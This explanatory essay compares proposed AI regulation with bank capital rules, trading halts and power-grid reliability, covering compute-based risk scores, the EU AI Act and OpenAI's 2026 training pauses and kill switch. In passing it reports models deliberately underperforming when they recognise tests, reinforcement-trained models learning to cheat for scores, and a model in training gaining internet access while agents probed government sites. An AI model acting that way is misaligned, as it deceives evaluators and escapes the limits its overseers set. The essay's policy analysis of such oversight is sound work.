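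Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have attacked the model. Each tester's hours are multiplied by one weight for independence and another for access, because testers who can inspect a model's internals learn more than those who can only send it messages. The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and on long, unfamiliar tasks.

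Mehta works through the example of Model X, a hypothetical research agent used by about 400 of a developer's staff. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only staff can use it, but it writes to a pipeline that feeds production software, so its reach is 0.15 instead of close to zero. Multiplying training operations, autonomy and reach gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

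Because the developer has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, the regulator sets that figure aside and uses the cautious end of each range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. Mehta's principle is that secrecy should put a developer at a disadvantage.

The principle is good, but the example doesn't quite illustrate it. If the developer had disclosed every tool and proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious score would still have been 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is in the top tier. Proving that reach was exactly 0.15 would have lowered the score to 3.8 × 10²⁵, safely below that tier. But reach depends on what other systems do with the agent's output, which the developer may not know. So the developer is penalized partly for ignorance that more disclosure cannot fix.

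Testing is the next problem for Model X:

| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 counted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Its robustness score is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short tests but less reliably on long tasks. Four restrictions follow:

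- The agent may write only to approved destinations outside its own network.
- It may not write to the production pipeline until an independent auditor has checked it.
- The developer may not give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before the regulator reconsiders its tier.

Every threshold in the example is illustrative, and so are the weights. Mehta would set them from the results of a pilot.

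The weights given to testing hours would affect what developers do, so they matter as much as the thresholds. If the safety institute could inspect Model X's internals, its 80 hours would count as 80 instead of 32, which would reward the developer for giving access. But the developer's own team could reach the floor without outsiders by working about 3,330 hours. That is less than two years' work for one person, a trivial cost for a company that spends billions on training. Requiring a minimum number of outside hours would make the testers more independent, which Mehta's proposed discount for hours spent on weaknesses that others had already examined would not do.

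### Watching the whole industry

So far the scheme is microprudential, because it scores one model at a time. It becomes macroprudential when the coordinator adds up the scores and looks for links between developers.

Mehta proposes designating major providers of computing power, and developers whose failure or compromise would harm the wider AI ecosystem, as "systemically important AI institutions". These institutions would face stricter requirements across all their systems, while small projects would face little paperwork. Mehta lists criteria for designation, such as how much computing power an institution controls and how many others depend on it, but gives no formula like the one for banks.

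"Failure" also has to be defined more carefully for AI developers than for banks. A bank usually endangers others because it is running out of money or its customers fear it will. An AI developer could endanger others even while profitable, for example by releasing a model that leaks its customers' secrets, and its bankruptcy might do no harm beyond forcing customers to find another supplier. A plan for keeping services running after bankruptcy would not limit the harm from a dangerous model.

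The scheme's version of the countercyclical buffer relies on a Capability Surge Index, which mainly tracks how fast the designated developers' combined compute-at-risk has been rising. Mehta adds two faster signals: models crossing danger thresholds that regulators have set in advance, and how fast scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. Requirements would tighten for everyone during a surge and relax when progress slows. As with the credit gap, officials could depart from the index but would have to explain publicly why.

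The index has a serious flaw because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. Suppose five developers have identical models, each with an autonomy of 1. One of them then builds a system twice as autonomous. That system scores 1 as the new leader, and the other four drop to 0.5. If compute and reach stay the same, the industry's combined score falls by 40%, even though its most advanced system is now twice as autonomous. If all five had doubled their autonomy together, the score would not have changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and it may be one for deciding which model deserves the most scrutiny today. But detecting a surge requires a fixed scale for autonomy and reach. Otherwise, detection has to rely mostly on the two faster signals.

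Even an index with a fixed scale can be slow to show a change. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's data ran to late 2025, about a year and a half after the change it found. An official might have noticed sooner, but two good measures still gave start dates six months apart, and Mehta wants the index to respond within weeks or a few quarters.

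Relaxing the rules in quiet times is also harder to justify than it is for banks. A bank can use its capital buffer to absorb losses in a crisis, but last year's red-teaming leaves a developer no similar reserve. Mehta defends relaxation mostly on political grounds, arguing that rules that visibly loosen when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but a slowdown doesn't make models already in use less dangerous, so it better justifies easing the requirements for new models than lifting restrictions on old ones.

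The coordinator would also track what developers have in common, including training data, cloud providers, software tools and staff who move between them. An alarm would go off if, for example, the same kind of jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) worked on systems from two developers in one reporting period. This is the most distinctively macroprudential part of the proposal, and probably the most useful, because no developer can see these patterns alone. But if jailbreaks often transfer between models, the alarm might go off constantly, so officials would first need to know how many shared jailbreaks are normal. Mehta accepts that such measurements do not yet exist, and points out that bank regulators spent decades building the reporting systems that produce their own measurements.

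### The European Union's systemic-risk category

The closest legal precedent for designating important developers, as Mehta proposes, is in the EU's AI Act. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of business users.

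The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties have been binding since August 2025. A code of practice published the month before sets out how to meet them, and the Commission can impose fines under the Act for breaches from August 2026. Mehta's scheme, by contrast, has not yet had a pilot.

The two would identify different risks. The Act classifies individual models, so a company with several models just below the threshold is not itself designated. The compute presumption stays fixed until the Commission changes it, however fast the industry advances. Counting one model's business users would not reveal a flaw shared by five different models.

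The Act places some duties on developers before a model reaches the market, but Mehta notes that it largely leaves out tools meant only for internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed closing a similar gap in the United States. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally.

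### Stress tests for financial firms that use AI

Bank-style rules need the least adaptation when the regulated firms are financial ones. Meng and Chen want regulators to test whether the AI models that these firms use would fail together. Besides simulating the usual recession, the tests would introduce an error common to many firms' models, measure how similar the models are, and track the further damage as the models learn from prices distorted by their own mistakes. Firms whose models closely resembled everyone else's would have to hold more capital.

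Between tests, regulators could follow an AI Monoculture Index:

index = *φ* × *ρ* × *β*

*φ* is the share of institutions that use AI, *ρ* is the similarity of their AI signals, and *β* is how strongly a wrong price changes an asset's real value. Suppose many models underestimate a company's prospects. Their users sell its shares, and lenders see the price fall and charge the company more interest, which actually weakens it.

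Meng and Chen put the three quantities at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which makes the index about 0.12. Their formula replaces the branching ratio with the index divided by price impact (how far an order of a given size moves the price). They estimate this ratio at 0.15 to 0.35, which implies a price impact between about 0.34 and 0.78 when the index is 0.12. The same index value could therefore indicate a moderate problem or a severe one, so a regulator would also have to measure price impact.

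Meng and Chen's model uses price impact in a puzzling way. In a deep market, with plenty of buyers and sellers, an order barely moves the price, so price impact is low. In the model, price impact falls as AI spreads, because dealers can partly predict the orders of similar AI traders. Meng and Chen describe this as a loss of market depth, but by their own definition of price impact, the market has become deeper. Their formula also divides by price impact, which makes a deep market more dangerous than a thin one, when we would expect the opposite. Their claim that the danger accelerates as adoption grows depends on this step, so the step needs a better explanation.

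The estimates that go into the index are also shaky. The figure for *ρ* comes from investment returns, which differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using firms than between other pairs. The figure for *β* comes from how long prices stay away from the values that analysts' forecasts imply, and Meng and Chen concede that this mixes feedback with ordinary learning. They inferred adoption from the growing similarity of portfolios, so the index may count the same trend twice. If the popularity of index funds raised both *φ* and *ρ* by 10%, the index would rise by 21% without anyone adopting more AI.

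Portfolios became slightly more similar. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between two portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. It reached 0.131 during the Covid-19 crisis, which fits the worry that investors move together under stress, though people also do that without AI.

Testing the models directly would be better than inferring their similarity from portfolios. A regulator could give every large firm's model the same thousand market scenarios and compare the answers, much as Ross and colleagues did with seven models. Meng and Chen tentatively suggest a limit of 0.5 on *ρ* for systemically important firms. In their simulations, lowering *ρ* from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the extra losses from 52% to 8%.

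Capital can absorb these losses because they are financial. If a bank would lose 4% of its risk-weighted assets in a crash, the estimated increase of 18% to 54% would raise the loss to between 4.7% and 6.2%. The bank would need up to 2.2 percentage points more capital to cover the difference, close to the usual maximum of the countercyclical buffer.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

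Mehta acknowledges that AI developers lack several things that make bank regulation work, including a balance sheet. A bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, and most entries also appear in somebody else's books, so an auditor who doubts a loan can ask the borrower. No other party holds a matching record of an autonomy score of 0.70, so an auditor can't check it this way.

Developers have begun to publish figures that might one day fill part of this gap. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. It also reported that the company's monitors had blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents, and that in one week in July, 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. These figures are welcome but hard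 to interpret, because a low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. Accounting standards took a long time to settle similar ambiguities for banks. Anthropic also chose these measures itself.

Inspectors could compensate for some of this. Amodei proposes embedded assessors, independent experts who would have the same access as employees and check on site whether a company follows its safety rules. American regulators already keep examiners at the largest banks. An assessor could narrow the ranges in Mehta's first score by verifying how much computing power a training run used or which tools an agent has, but whether the model is safe would remain a matter of judgement.

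Mehta also argues that no market continuously prices the risk a developer poses. This is slightly out of date, because Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. But the share price seems unlikely to help a regulator much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that the shares rose about 7% on the morning that news spread of a delay to the company's next model. Investors may have approved of the caution, or index funds may have been buying because the shares were joining a major index that day. More importantly, shareholders care about losses that the company will bear. A bank's lenders lose money if it fails, so they have a reason to watch it. But if a stolen model helps criminals attack hospitals, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares. Stricter liability would shift more of that loss to shareholders, up to the limit of what the company could pay.

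The most serious difference between banks and AI developers is that AI developers have no lender of last resort. When sound banks cannot borrow, a central bank can create money and lend it to them. Governments could likewise pay to keep a bankrupt AI developer's services running, but no authority can recall a model after thieves have copied it, or make leaked medical records private again. Protection against such harms therefore depends on preventive rules, which rest on much weaker measurements for AI than for banks.

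Finally, AI changes faster than credit. Banks can get a year's notice of a higher countercyclical buffer, and in that time a problem that doubled every 3.6 months would grow tenfold. Mehta's shorter measuring periods are a sensible response, but a trend estimated from one quarter of data is less reliable than one estimated from ten years. Officials struggled to identify a credit boom even with decades of data.

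### Is there an equivalent of capital?

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that agentic AI has no equivalent of bank capital, for three reasons. A bank can add up its losses in money, but there is no agreed exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a mistaken payment and a broken rule. A pound of capital also covers a pound of loss wherever it arises, while one AI safeguard cannot replace another. Extra human reviewers, for example, do not help to restore a deleted database. Finally, capital works only if money can make good the loss later, which it cannot do when the harm is irreversible.

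These proposals would replace the single capital figure with a list of acceptable combinations of safeguards. For one agent, a company might choose between having a person approve every payment and capping payments at a small sum. For another agent, which could delete the only copy of some records, no amount of monitoring would be enough, and the company would have to remove the agent's ability to delete them.

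Mehta had answered a similar objection a month earlier. A critic might say that ratios, tiers and buffers create false confidence by making estimates built on estimates look rigorous. Mehta replied that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules, not their form, and that its scores are provisional measures for a pilot to test and, if necessary, reject.

This reply partly succeeds. Capital absorbs losses and also makes risky growth expensive. Mehta's requirements can make risky growth expensive, because a developer that wants to give a powerful agent more tools must first pay for testing and accept delays. But they cannot absorb a loss, so "buffer" is a misleading name for them and "restrictions" would be more accurate.

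The two papers disagree less in practice than they appear to. Nagaraj and Lee object to treating safeguards as interchangeable, and in Mehta's scheme a good score on one measure does not cancel a bad score on another. Nagaraj and Lee also want prevention, and most of the restrictions on Model X prevent harmful actions rather than compensate for them afterwards.

But Mehta's first score leaves out something that Nagaraj and Lee consider essential, which is whether anyone can undo the damage. Their formula for severity is

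severity = magnitude × (1 − *ψ*),

where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. If monitors catch 80% of an agent's mistakes in time and staff can reverse 90% of those, *ψ* is 0.72, and the expected severity is 28% of the full damage. If nobody can reverse the mistakes, *ψ* is zero however good the monitors are. Two agents with the same compute, autonomy and reach get the same score from Mehta, even if one drafts payments for approval and the other sends them irrevocably. Adding a factor for reversibility would be a modest change, and it would direct the strictest rules at the harms for which there is no lender of last resort.

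### Does training compute still track capability?

Mehta's first score and the EU's presumption both start from training compute. It is the easiest quantity to audit because a training run uses chips and electricity, which leave records. But if a developer can build a more capable model with less compute, even an accurate compute figure may be a misleading measure of capability.

Signs of this appeared in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 had used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

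Mehta's example assumed three times as much compute. If a developer trained an equally capable Model X with 10²⁶ operations, the model's cautious score would be 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than half the top-tier threshold, although it could do the same damage. Mehta calls the first factor "effective" compute, which usually means compute adjusted for better algorithms, but gives no method for the adjustment. To make it, regulators would have to estimate how efficient each developer's secret methods are, and compute would no longer be easy to audit.

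OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as an alternative. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers would agree on common limits and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity calls it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

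Loss has a different blind spot. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code, solve problems and act as assistants. The figures that IT之家 took from Kaplan's post show how much this can matter. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

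| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warned that developers could learn to manipulate the loss once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. This is risky because a model trained that way can learn to cheat to get a high score. thezvi pointed out that losses are hard to compare across developers, who split text into units differently and train on different data.

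Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. These follow capability more closely than compute does, but the results arrive late because a model cannot be tested before it exists. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately do badly when they recognise a test. Developers must plan their compute months ahead, so a regulator could use planned compute to decide which training runs to watch. It could also watch any developer whose earlier models scored highly, and wait to choose restrictions until it has tested the finished model.

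## Delays, trading halts and pauses

Friction is any delay, approval step or separation that slows decisions or their spread. Most organisations try to remove it, but some add it on purpose. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far, and OpenAI twice paused the training of its most capable models in 2026.

### How a delay can stabilise a system

A delay helps most when it interrupts reinforcing feedback. Suppose 100 people have just sold a share, and each sale sets off 1.2 more on average. After ten rounds, there will have been about 3,100 more sales, and the cascade will still be growing. If the exchange stops trading for a while, some sellers may cancel their orders and some buyers may arrive, which could lower that average to 0.8. The 100 sales would then lead to only 400 more in total. But if nobody learns anything or changes their mind during the halt, the average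 will still be 1.2 when trading resumes, and the exchange will only have postponed the crash.

Delays do harm when they slow balancing feedback. If a shower takes 20 seconds to respond to the tap, people tend to turn it too far, scald themselves and then turn it too far back. In a falling market, the balancing feedback comes from bargain hunters, and a trading halt keeps them out along with the panicking sellers.

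Different kinds of friction have different drawbacks. Suppose a company's AI agent normally pays up to £4,000 of bills an hour. A fault makes it send £20,000 an hour to the wrong accounts, and nobody notices for five hours. With no friction, the company loses £100,000.

| Kind of friction | Rule | Loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | Money leaves the account after 24 hours | Nothing, because staff cancel the payments in time | Every supplier waits a day |
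| Multi-person approval | Two employees check each payment, and each misses 10% of errors | £1,000, or £10,000 if the second simply trusts the first | Staff time |
| Speed limit | The agent may pay out £5,000 an hour | Up to £25,000 | Large genuine bills have to wait |
| Automatic halt | Payments stop once they pass £10,000 in an hour | About £10,000 | A false alarm stops genuine payments too |

An automatic halt causes almost no delay on a normal day, which makes it attractive for markets, where even short waits are expensive. But some damage can occur before the halt takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no intervention during operation can prevent harm that is complete before anyone can act. A waiting period or prior approval is therefore better for irreversible decisions.

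### Trading halts in the United States

Stock markets are the best evidence on deliberate delays because they record every trade. American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% at any time stops trading for the rest of the day.

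Regulators arrived at these numbers by trial and error, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts. The first circuit breakers were introduced after the crash of October 1987, with thresholds set in points on the Dow Jones index. The lower threshold was 250 points, about 12% of the index in 1988. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of the index. By October 1997 the lower threshold was 350 points, but that was only 4.5% of the index. When the Dow crossed it, trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the market fell to the next threshold, at 7%.

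The SEC then approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the market fell 9% and rebounded, so the present thresholds replaced them in 2012. A fixed compute threshold for AI models could go out of date in the same way.

Nothing triggered the 7% rule until March 2020, when it stopped trading four times in eight trading days as Covid-19 spread.

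| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had started trading. Investors had been selling index futures overnight. The halt therefore worked more like a late opening than an interruption of trading.

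The exchanges reviewed these events with advisers from firms such as Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that the halt mechanism had worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The SEC also saw no sign of harm, but it considered the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive.

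The SEC's caution seems right. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The US central bank also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending on the 17th, so the effects of the halts and of this support are hard to separate.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would end it for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

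*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market. They delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with new information, and contributed to volatility.

The spacing of the thresholds probably made things worse. When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would end trading for the day, compared with 13 in the United States. A Chinese investor who might need cash that afternoon therefore had a good reason to sell at once.

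### The magnet effect

The "magnet effect" is the tendency of a circuit breaker to pull prices towards its threshold. Suppose you have borrowed money to buy shares, and the market is down 6% with a halt due at 7%. Once trading stops, you cannot sell, whatever the news, so you may sell now even if you would otherwise have waited. Other investors reason the same way, and their combined selling triggers the halt.

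*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a stock market in which trading halts if prices fall to a set threshold. As the simulated market approaches the threshold, prices swing more violently, trading volume surges, and large falls become more likely. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker lowers share prices and makes a fall to the threshold more likely than it would be without one.

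Theoretical support for circuit breakers is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the case for them is more favorable in models where traders have different information, such as a 1991 model by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein. In a fast crash, buyers stay away because they cannot tell what price they will end up paying. A halt gives them time to see how much others want to sell before buying.

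The evidence from March 2020 is also mixed. The Golub Center observed that prices fell faster as they neared the 7% threshold, as the magnet effect would predict. But this is partly due to selection, because a day on which prices slowed at 6% would not have been in the sample. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in defending their rules, though its analysis used detailed records of trades and quotes.

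Chen and colleagues report that real market data support their model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that stocks with their own daily price limits show a related pull toward those limits. On one measure, the pull became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. But this result comes from a small group of stocks that were rising to their upper limits while the market collapsed, so it is weak evidence about panic selling.

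A magnet effect probably exists, but its strength seems to depend on the halt rule. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance, but an overnight halt can ruin an investor who has to repay a loan that day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakened the effect in its model.

A halt can also be pointless when the news is bad enough to justify the fall in prices. Hui Chen, the lead author of the model, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". No pause could have prevented the losses that the pandemic was about to cause companies.

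AI rules could also have a magnet effect. If developers knew that all large training runs would have to stop once models reached a certain score, each would have a reason to start its next run early. Nobody has tested how strong this effect would be.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new equipment. He reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at about even. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

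Some made-up numbers show why doubt was reasonable. Suppose that on any given night there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. When the alarm sounds, an attack is only about 1% likely, even if the system never misses a real one. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds the alarm, the probability rises to about 91%. Waiting a few minutes for the second system is therefore very valuable if there is still time to act, and a missile from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive.

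The Petrov incident proves little about delays in general. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. We admire his hesitation because he was right, but it would look like a fatal mistake if an attack had been under way. His judgement also helped as much as any delay, since an officer who waited ten minutes and then passed on the alarm would have left his superiors with less time to question it.

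### OpenAI's two pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's first pause in 2026 to the Hugging Face hacking incident in July and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model at that level could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance.

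OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research systems. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The second pause began after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

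The September run took longer to stop than it should have. A staff member acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people unsure whether to stop it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule covered only the most serious alerts, so it may not have applied in September.

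OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's new safeguards, including Control Room, a central system that must give permission before a model in any research job can produce output. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds, whether or not the job's own software carries out the order. If Control Room fails, models used in frontier research cannot run until it recovers (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*).

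This is an improvement, and the default is sensible because a breakdown stops the research instead of leaving no way to stop it. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order. A faster switch would not have settled the confusion in September about whether to use it.

### What would make a pause binding?

OpenAI chose both pauses itself. In its rules, it promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) points out that this promise is voluntary. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI was rewriting the framework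 when it announced the first pause.

Other developers have also committed to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But companies can disagree about whether this has happened. In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading companies all signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development altogether.

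Governments have mostly asked developers to prepare for a pause. The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring leading developers to have a safety policy, though these developers largely choose their own thresholds. In the United States, a Kill Switch Act was before Congress in August 2026, according to Forkast.

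A stock exchange's circuit breaker has several advantages over these promises. Anyone can calculate whether the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, the rule stops every exchange at once, and traders cannot override it. A developer's threshold depends on tests of an unreleased model, and the people who interpret those tests work for the company that would lose money by stopping. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. For this requirement to be binding, someone outside the company would have to judge the documents and have the power to refuse permission to continue.

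The expected penalty for training during a pause would also have to exceed the gain. If an extra month of training is worth $1 billion to a developer and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $2 billion. The AI Act caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost the company much more.

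### When friction backfires

Rivals may keep going while a careful developer waits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew this contrast in August. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls about 9% behind a rival that started level with it. If it stops for six months, the rival's models would be more than three times as capable on the same measure. So one company can pause briefly on its own without falling far behind, but a long pause would probably need an agreement or a law that also covered its rivals.

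Short pauses also add little time. Two weeks would extend a 24-month margin for error by only about 2%. The value of a short pause depends on what people fix during it, and OpenAI, at least, used its first pause to secure the systems it was worried about.

A pause can delay defence as well as attack. OpenAI's stricter security rules also stopped some of its safety research, and it had to move that work to the new systems first so that it could resume sooner. A waiting period for every change to a bank's software would delay urgent security patches. Exceptions for defensive work would help, but the same research can often serve both attack and defence, and anyone who wants to avoid the delay has a reason to call their work defensive.

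Sornette and colleagues reply that friction can sustain competition by limiting disasters that would hurt even the fastest companies. They point out that finance, aviation and nuclear command all accept delays despite intense competitive pressure. But in finance and aviation, regulators impose most of the friction on all competitors, so these examples support common rules more than voluntary restraint.

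Rules that apply to every developer can still favour large companies. A three-month wait for approval uses up a quarter of the cash of a start-up that has enough for a year, while an established developer can sell its existing models in the meantime. Some developers now release a model to selected partners first. This can give hospitals and software companies time to prepare for new attacks, but it also favours the chosen partners by giving them a head start over their competitors. That head start is easier to defend for a hospital repairing its systems than for a hedge fund looking for better trades.

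## Spare capacity, separation and recovery in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity, water and payments, that the rest of society needs to function. An operator such as a power company can't pause service until a crisis passes, so it has to keep the service running while parts of it fail. Operators rely on spare capacity, separation between parts, and practice at restarting whatever stops.

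### The N-1 rule

Under the N-1 rule, a grid with *N* components must keep working after it loses any one of them. Suppose three power lines supply a city. Each can carry 100 megawatts (MW) and normally carries 60. If one line fails, its 60 MW shifts to the other two, which then carry 90 each. The power shifts almost instantly, so the lines must already have the spare capacity when the failure happens.

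Now suppose demand grows until each line carries 70 MW. Each still has 30 MW to spare, but if one fails, the other two have to carry 105 MW each. An overloaded line heats up and sags, so protective equipment disconnects it. The last line then has to carry 210 MW and disconnects too. With an extra 10 MW per line, a fault that was harmless before now causes a blackout. The safe limit is just under 67 MW per line, because two lines can carry at most 200 MW between them.

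If *n* identical lines share a load equally, each can carry up to (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity and the others can still take over when one fails. That is half with two lines, two-thirds with three and 90% with ten, so each line needs less spare capacity when more lines share the load. Electricity does not divide evenly in a real grid, so operators use computers to simulate the loss of each important component.

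The rule covers one failure at a time. Once the city is down to two lines carrying 90 each, losing one would put all 180 on the other. Operators have to restore the margin quickly, for example by starting a power station inside the city. North American rules generally give them 30 minutes at most. If faults are independent and happen ten times a year, the chance of another within half an hour is about 1 in 1,750. The rule offers much less protection when one cause produces several faults at once.

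### The 2003 blackout and mandatory rules

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The failures began in Ohio, where three major lines sagged between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. All three were carrying less than their rated limit, so they had less spare capacity than their ratings implied. The control room's alarm software had failed about an hour earlier, and nobody there had noticed. Shortly after 4:05 another line overloaded and disconnected, and the cascade was over in about seven minutes.

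The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable. Operators had roughly an hour when they could have cut off some customers in Ohio to keep the power on for everyone else. The report's first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

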